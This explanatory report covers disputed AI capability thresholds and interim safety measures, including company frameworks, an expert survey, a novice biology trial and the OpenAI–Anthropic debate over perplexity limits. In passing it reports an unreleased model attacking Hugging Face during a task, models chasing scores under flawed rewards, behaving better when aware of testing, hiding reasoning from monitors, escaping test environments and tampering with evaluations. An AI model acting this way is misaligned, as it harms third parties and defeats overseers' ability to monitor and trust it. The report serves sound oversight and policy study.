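# Interim safety measures while dangerous AI capability thresholds remain disputed

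## What are capability thresholds and interim measures?

An interim safety measure is a temporary restriction or duty that an AI developer or a government takes on before anyone has settled how capable an AI model must be to count as dangerous. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, or at which its developer must not train or release it without them. Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and computer security. Several AI companies have published thresholds since 2023, but the wording differs, partly because there is no agreed meaning for key terms such as "significant" when describing help with a weapon.

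### The stages of a model's life

Thresholds apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The newest Claude models from Anthropic, GPT models from OpenAI and Gemini models from Google are frontier models. Most of their predecessors from two years ago no longer are, because newer models are more capable.

A frontier model begins with pretraining, in which it acquires its basic abilities by learning to predict text from a vast collection of documents. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Pretraining produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which they set the model tasks and reward good results. Next, the company's own staff use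 the model, often for research towards its successor. Finally, the company releases it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process slightly differently, into a research stage that includes all training, internal deployment, and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances.

An AI model can be dangerous before it is released. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI now holds that frontier training should run without any live internet access.

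In the second half of 2026, developers held models back at every one of these stages. OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning in the summer, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic acted at the other three stages, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, introduced a 14-day wait before staff may use a newly trained model for research on future ones, and paused the general release of new advanced models.

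The choice of stage matters because the available evidence changes during development. A restriction before pretraining has to rest on forecasts, the planned size of the training run or the state of the company's security, because there is no model to test yet. The company can test the model before release, but staff may already be using it by then.

### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

There are several ways to define a capability threshold that a model would cross if it could walk a novice through making a biological weapon, and they require quite different measurements.

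A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one at the point where a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's threshold is met when a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon's refers to a non-expert who could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, treats these as slight variations on one threshold, "non-expert uplift". Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the model beyond what other resources provide. One way to measure it is to give some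 volunteers the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how far each group gets.

A risk threshold states a probability of harm, a size of harm, or both. To apply one, an assessor needs to know much more than what the model can do. In a hypothetical example, ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and the model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The model then adds 0.009 expected attacks a year, or roughly one every 110 years. If a hundred groups try, the same model adds one every 11 years. The risk is ten times higher because more groups try, and testing the model can't show how many will. Companies therefore tend to state the size of harm and leave the probability vague. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework defines systemic risk by harm that a model could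 "foreseeably" cause, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, usually counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a processor. It is practical because a developer knows before training starts how much computation a model will use. But it does not measure what the model knows about biology. Two developers could use the same amount of computation, one training on text full of virology papers and the other on text without them, and produce very different models that fall on the same side of the threshold.

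The Frontier Model Forum also lists a fourth type, the outcome-based threshold, which is defined by how much a model would contribute to a threat scenario. Meta's framework uses this type. In practice it is similar to a capability threshold, because both depend on what a person can achieve with the model.

Capability thresholds have become the usual choice for biology. The Forum presents them as a compromise because they are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than compute. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes them as a proxy for risk. This proxy can mislead, because a novice with excellent instructions still needs a laboratory and materials. For that reason, the Forum recommends using its consensus threshold mainly to decide when further assessment or safeguards are due, rather than to declare a model dangerous.

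### How company frameworks use thresholds

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce one, and twelve had done so when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes.

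Under a framework, a company names a capability in advance, tests its models for it, and states which safeguards it will apply if a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development, even if the company plans no release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

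Anthropic has a threshold for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It pairs this threshold with classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, continual attempts to find ways around the defences, and security controls against theft of the model's weights.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) divides the frameworks into nine parts. The table shows how many of twelve companies had each part in their framework, according to the March and December 2025 editions.

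| Element | What the company sets out | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk without new safeguards | 9 | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on what the model will do | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a model | 8 | 9 |
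| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building one | 7 | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that brings out the model's best performance | 7 | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 10 | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 | 12 |

These counts show only whether a framework includes a measure, regardless of how strong the measure is. Anthropic and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, both count as having deployment safeguards, although Cohere's framework deals mainly with problems such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. The thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

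Some of the entries are also out of date. METR's December count used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

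Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to halt. If it has, or is about to have, a model able to automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. GovAI, an independent research organisation, judged on balance that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments a company would not keep, though it left open whether the change will do good overall. That seems fair, but Anthropic's tick in METR's row for halting development now represents a considerably weaker commitment.

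OpenAI has changed its documents too. In May 2026 it added a second framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first drafted in 2023. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Anthropic has shifted its policy in a similar direction. The policy still lists thresholds, but at each one it now calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control, rather than the fixed safety level that earlier versions prescribed.

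### What makes a measure interim

Capability thresholds work only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed them. Interim measures apply when no one can tell, or when the parties disagree.

An interim measure takes effect before it is settled whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was then preparing, "may meet" the Critical level for cyberattack capability. Without waiting to find out whether it did, the company paused its internal work on the model until that work could meet stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports.

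An interim measure has an end, or at least a condition for review. For Astra, the end was a security standard. Anthropic's pretraining delay lasts at least six weeks, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic judges its own progress, which is an obvious weakness, but the condition still distinguishes the delay from a standing safeguard such as the company's biological classifiers, which it commits to maintain or improve without a stated end.

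An interim measure also does not commit the parties to a view on where the threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributed the pretraining delay to a higher standard of safety and not to any incident or specific concern. People who think the next model will be harmless and people who think it should never be built can both accept six weeks of security work. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, so taking an interim measure does not show that a company has given up on thresholds.

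A case from February 2026 shows the third feature without the second. Anthropic (2026) reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. It had already promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so the report was due whichever way the threshold decision went. Because that promise had no stated end, it is better described as a standing precaution than as an interim measure.

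Interim measures need not stop anything. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, what ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* calls "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Training can continue under such an arrangement. What changes is that people outside the company can see some of the evidence. The main kinds of measure are these:

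| Kind of measure | What it restricts | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary safeguards | What users can get from a model, and who can reach its weights | The developer |
| Pause | A training run, internal work or a release, until a date or condition | The developer, alone or together with rivals |
| Waiting period | Use of a finished model for a fixed number of days | The developer |
| Joint evaluation | Reliance on one party's tests | Two or more developers, or a developer and a government testing body |
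| Information exchange | Secrecy about incidents, test results and methods | Developers and governments |
| Outside or embedded evaluators | The company's sole control over the evidence | The developer, which grants access, and an independent assessor |
| Technical verification | The chance to break a promise unnoticed | The party that made the promise and the party that checks it |
| Government requirements | Training, internal use or release without the tests or reports that the law demands | Legislatures and regulators |

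## Why is there no agreement on where dangerous capability begins?

Developers need interim measures mainly because they disagree about when a model becomes dangerous. They disagree about which ability matters, which measure tracks it, what a test result shows, and how much risk is acceptable. Someone who says that a model is over the threshold rarely says which of these the claim depends on, so two people can argue for a long time without noticing that they accept the same evidence.

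### Four separate disagreements

Company frameworks list only the dangerous abilities that somebody has already thought of. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to have transformative new abilities soon, and writes in an essay on OpenAI's website that "we may not be testing for them today". If he is right, every framework may be missing the most important ability.

People who agree on which ability is dangerous can still disagree about how to measure it. For biological weapons, a developer could ask the model written questions about virology, or run what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation, which measures uplift by having novices attempt the key steps. Written questions are far cheaper, but they stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test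 of general knowledge, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Companies have since stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating, and a threshold based on MMLU would no longer separate one frontier model from another.

Test results can be interpreted in more than one way, partly because they depend on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate low- and high-elicitation forecasts for the same three benchmarks, because AI agents do better after testers optimise the agents' prompts and tools. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that testers didn't try hard enough to find it. High scores are also ambiguous, because knowledge that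 a model shows in writing may not help anyone do laboratory work.

The fourth disagreement would remain even if the tests were perfect. Suppose two officials accept that a model makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete one step in producing a virus. One thinks any increase is intolerable when the harm could be a pandemic. The other thinks that few novices will try and nearly all who do will fail at some other step.

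### What experts agreed on in 2024

The broadest evidence on expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In September and October 2024, the researchers invited 379 experts from government, business, academia and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). 166 experts took part, though not all of them finished. The table shows the five statements with the most support and the five with the least.

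| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should scrutinise a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
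| There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Most of this agreement is about procedure. The experts knew who should not set thresholds alone and wanted outsiders to be able to check the thresholds, but were much less sure what they should be. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Opinions varied most on whether to define some thresholds by training compute, and almost as much on whether crossing a capability threshold should decide if development pauses. The standard deviations on those two questions were just under 1, compared with 1.41 for answers spread evenly over the five options, so the experts seem to have been more unsure than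 polarised.

Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of the sample, were less in favor of companies notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33 for other respondents). They were also less worried that the limits of current tests make such thresholds hard to set (0.67 against 1.46). They may know the tests better, or they may have an interest in trusting them, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

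The questionnaire also had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made respondents more likely to accept them. Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation alongside it with 45 participants, some of whom doubted that risk thresholds were practical. One wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

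Companies' thresholds are most alike in biology, which also has the most direct evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured their capabilities rather than their safeguards.

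Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no instruction in biology. They had goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, but had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

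The numbers are too small to conclude that the models were no help. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in a novice's chances to a roughly two-and-a-half-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

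Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with AI models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without, and did so about six days sooner. The group with AI models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial, they estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

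There are good reasons not to apply this result to the models of December 2026. The participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. They struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, the kind of error that better models make less often. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology-specific tools that already reduce it. The participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten never uploaded an image, though those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

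However, the trial also made the work easier in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so even a much higher success rate would not have shown that a novice could make a virus alone.

Even a precise answer would not settle where the threshold lies. If the true figure were 1.42, an assessor could not determine from the wording whether that counts as "significantly help" in Anthropic's threshold or "meaningful" help in OpenAI's.

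### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on prediction

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed using a measure of general ability instead of relying only on a list of dangers. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is the average error a model makes when it predicts the next piece of a text. Models process text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a text of *N* tokens, the formula is

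$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 0. If it always gave the right token a probability of one half, it would score 0.69. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to the power *L*, so the perplexity in that case is 2, and the model is as uncertain as a person choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better throughout.

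OpenAI measures this on what the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of company code, which it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki published these values:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
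| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

The middle column is *e* to the power −*L*, assuming natural logarithms. The differences look small because they are averaged over all tokens, many of which are easy to predict. The remaining errors are concentrated in the hard tokens.

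Pachocki argues for perplexity as the measure because benchmarks go out of date within a few years, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity since its early models and new abilities have kept appearing as it fell. He also expects AI to speed up research on pretraining, perhaps with a sudden run of discoveries as soon as 2027. A limit on the result of pretraining would apply whether people or AI had made the discoveries.

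He therefore proposes that developers commit to a common limit: they would not go below a stated log-perplexity, considered together with other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy on 30 November. In a statement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said that, alongside other evaluations, it offered the most promising basis for shared thresholds. OpenAI proposed that permission to pass the first threshold should depend mainly on monitorability, or how well people or other programs can tell what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they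 have improved.

This condition avoids part of the dispute, because developers would only have to agree on whether they could still tell what a model at 0.70 was doing, not on whether it could help make a weapon. They would still need a test for that. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) notes that the statement sets no number or deadline, names no referee, and gives governments no role.

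A numerical threshold may be needed soon. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761 and an unreleased model from November at 0.732. Another improvement of the same size would bring OpenAI to 0.703, at the edge of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities.

He concedes four weaknesses:

- **Comparison between companies.** Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data.
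- **Distance from real tasks.** Nobody cares about predicting tokens for its own sake, and a value of 0.70 does not tell anyone what the model can do.
- **Progress outside pretraining.** Written step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
- **An unknown floor.** Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can never reach 0, and nobody knows how low it can go.

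Not knowing the lowest possible loss makes it hard to judge how much a given reduction matters. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the error that could be removed if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only 15% if it is 0.30. A limit set in equal steps of loss could therefore allow larger and larger gains in ability as models approached the minimum.

It is also unclear how anyone would choose the first limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pachocki accepts this and treats it as a reason to be careful about the next range. But it also means that his table records what happened and gives little guidance on where a dangerous ability will begin.

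### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss figures, and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, unless humans oversee it. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

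His main objection is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared loss with scores on a capabilities index, a single number that combines results on many benchmarks. Anthropic uses an internal version of the index developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation. These are some of the figures that 机器之心 reports from his post:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | Index score |
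|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.88, GPT-4.5, at 0.876, would have broken the limit. OpenAI could still have gone ahead with o3, at 0.902, even though it scored 12 points higher on the index. Loss also doesn't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, whose losses are equal although their scores are 15.5 points apart.

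Pachocki had already listed this weakness, and Kaplan adds how large it is. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's curve in a similar way. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which suggests that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit based on loss alone would have missed almost all of that progress.

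The relationship between loss and index scores has not become steadier since Kaplan's examples. Earlier, scores climbed while loss stood still. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell sharply and its models' scores rose too, but loss fell much faster than scores climbed. According to 机器之心, an analysis that METR published on 24 November found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in the index. A limit needs a more stable relationship between the two.

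The second drawback Kaplan raises is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people are rewarded for hitting it. A developer that wanted to stay above a loss limit could change how it ends pretraining, add other training goals, or use a different training method for which the usual loss is not a natural measure. The finished product might be just as good, and because customers do not pay for low loss, the developer would lose almost nothing by making the loss look worse. A developer that wanted a worse index score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and Kaplan thinks an audit would be more likely to catch the lie. This is a strong argument against a limit on loss alone, and it would apply even if every company acted in good faith, because engineers under a limit will look for improvements that do not count towards it.

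The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push developers to train smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this is more dangerous, because a mistake in how a task rewards the model can teach it to chase scores or misbehave. As evidence, he cites the scores of four recent Claude models in automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, at 2.67.

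This evidence is weaker. Kaplan calls it preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison is also between larger and smaller pretrained models, so it does not show what happens when a developer gives a small model much more reinforcement learning, which is what Kaplan fears.

OpenAI's worry about monitoring is the best argument on the other side. A better pretrained model can do more reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Kaplan accepts this and acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he answers that developers can improve the monitoring models in proportion and use them to catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a test environment or tampering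 with an evaluation. That may work for actions that leave a trace, but it is less reassuring about plans that a model has not yet acted on.

Kaplan would track several measures rather than set a single limit. He would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of the finished model's abilities and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He would also measure how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work still involves people. He would combine these measures with outside evaluators working inside the companies and a delay before a new model helps build its successor.

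The two companies are closer than the exchange suggests, since OpenAI also wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. They disagree about which measure should count most. Loss is available before reinforcement learning begins, when stopping would still waste relatively little work. An index score is a better guide to what the model can do, but it is only available late. Kaplan's objections do not justify dropping loss altogether, and he does not propose that.

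### Why two companies' scores do not compare

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The losses in the table, 0.225 for Claude models and 0.761 for OpenAI's, therefore don't show that Claude models are ahead.

Part of the problem is that companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total error of 200. The first company's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, which gives a loss of 0.80 per token. The second's cuts it into 200 longer tokens, which gives 1.00. If companies had to stop once loss fell below 0.90, the first would have to stop and the second could continue, although their models are equally good.

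This can distort even a single company's record. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve for OpenAI may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risk, suspects that the curve's shape is partly due to how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible.

Reporting the error per byte of text instead of per token fixes the tokenizer problem, as Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested. In the example, both models then score 0.29 bits per byte (200 divided by 1,000, then by 0.693 to convert to bits).

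The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI's test set is its own code, and a model trained on similar code will do better on it without being more capable in general. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer, which made the results comparable. MAI-2 Base got 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this access a special case. An industry-wide test set would have to be available to every developer for testing but kept out of everyone's training data, and someone would have to check the reported scores.

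Kaplan's preferred index has a similar problem. According to published notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built its version using Epoch's method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, and added many benchmarks of its own. Few results link these internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores do not match Epoch's published scores. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, which makes the three-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra hard to interpret.

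Computation is easier to measure than loss or ability, but it is becoming a worse guide. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold that laws in California and New York use to identify frontier models.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

People can agree on what to measure and still disagree on the threshold. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that its models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the study and the policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI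 in 2027* and finds the result unsurprising.

Cotra's reading could be consistent with Anthropic's judgement in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, because the company's models have improved a great deal since then.

The estimated speed-up in AI progress depends on which models an assessor counts. Mowshowitz notes that someone who counts only released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. That argument fails when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

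It also matters how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, AI alone has made research a little more than 1.5 times as fast. METR would not be surprised if overall progress were really as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times as fast. If AI's share of the increase stayed the same, AI alone would have made research about 1.15 times as fast in the first case and about twice as fast in the second. A reader could reasonably call a doubling dramatic but not a 15% increase.

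## Can parties who disagree about the threshold still agree on what to do now?

Two people who interpret METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress differently may still both want six weeks of extra security work. Most interim measures depend on this kind of agreement, and people have tried several ways to build it.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a promise of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", under which a developer would delay development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. He discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, who is Anthropic's president.

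His worked example concerns a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "if" is a model that could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that can't do both should not keep the model.

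Someone who expects this capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can both sign a commitment that requires safeguards only if testing finds the capability. The first expects important safeguards to be needed soon, while the second expects to pay for little more than testing.

But somebody still has to decide that the capability has appeared. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make and release a real weapon, with and without the model, which nobody can do. Karnofsky suggests laboratory trials, like the one by Hong and colleagues, and also having a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat window. The second method shows where novices need help but does not test any actual model. Failing written questions can show that a model lacks the capability, but passing them does not show that it is dangerous. Such questions were good enough in 2024, when Karnofsky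 thought the best models were not close to the capability, but they are much less useful once models pass them.

Karnofsky expected that testers would probably never be able to completely rule out a dangerous capability. He suggested a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when tests show the capability is near. This lowers the risk of noticing the capability too late, but the parties then have to agree on what counts as near.

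In practice, the developer decides what to do. In March 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and that a later version might reach the critical level within months. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) welcomed the disclosure and the faster work on safeguards that came with it, but objected that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and how to respond. Anthropic has acknowledged a related problem. GovAI explains that Anthropic's old policy attached very costly safeguards, or even a pause, to the higher thresholds, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached one.

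### A simple model of who accepts

Suppose a company is considering a six-week delay to a new model. A person who weighs only the expected harm and the cost should accept the delay when

$$p \times e \times H > C$$

where *p* is that person's probability that the model is dangerous, *e* is the share of the harm that the delay would prevent, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of the delay. Let the cost be 1, the harm 100 and the share prevented one half. These are invented numbers, and only their proportions matter.

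| Who | Probability that the model is dangerous | Expected harm prevented | After subtracting the cost | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An investor | 1% | 0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| An engineer | 5% | 2.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| An official | 40% | 20 | 19 | Yes |

The break-even probability is *C*/(*eH*), or 2%. The official puts the probability of danger at 40% and the engineer puts it at 5%, but they don't need to settle this disagreement because both estimates are above 2%. The investor's estimate of 1% is only four percentage points below the engineer's, but their disagreement matters because the break-even probability lies between their estimates. A new test that lowered the official's estimate from 40% to 20% would not change anyone's decision, since 20% is still above break-even.

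Cutting the cost of a measure can also do more to bring about agreement than arguing about the danger. If the company could do the same security work at a cost of 0.4, the investor would accept it too, without changing their mind about the model.

The same arithmetic explains the appeal of if-then commitments. Suppose testing costs 0.1 and always identifies a dangerous model, and the company delays only if the test identifies one. The investor's expected cost is then 0.1 for the test plus 0.01 for a 1% chance of a delay that costs 1, or 0.11 in total. The expected benefit is still 0.5, so the investor accepts the conditional promise despite refusing the unconditional delay.

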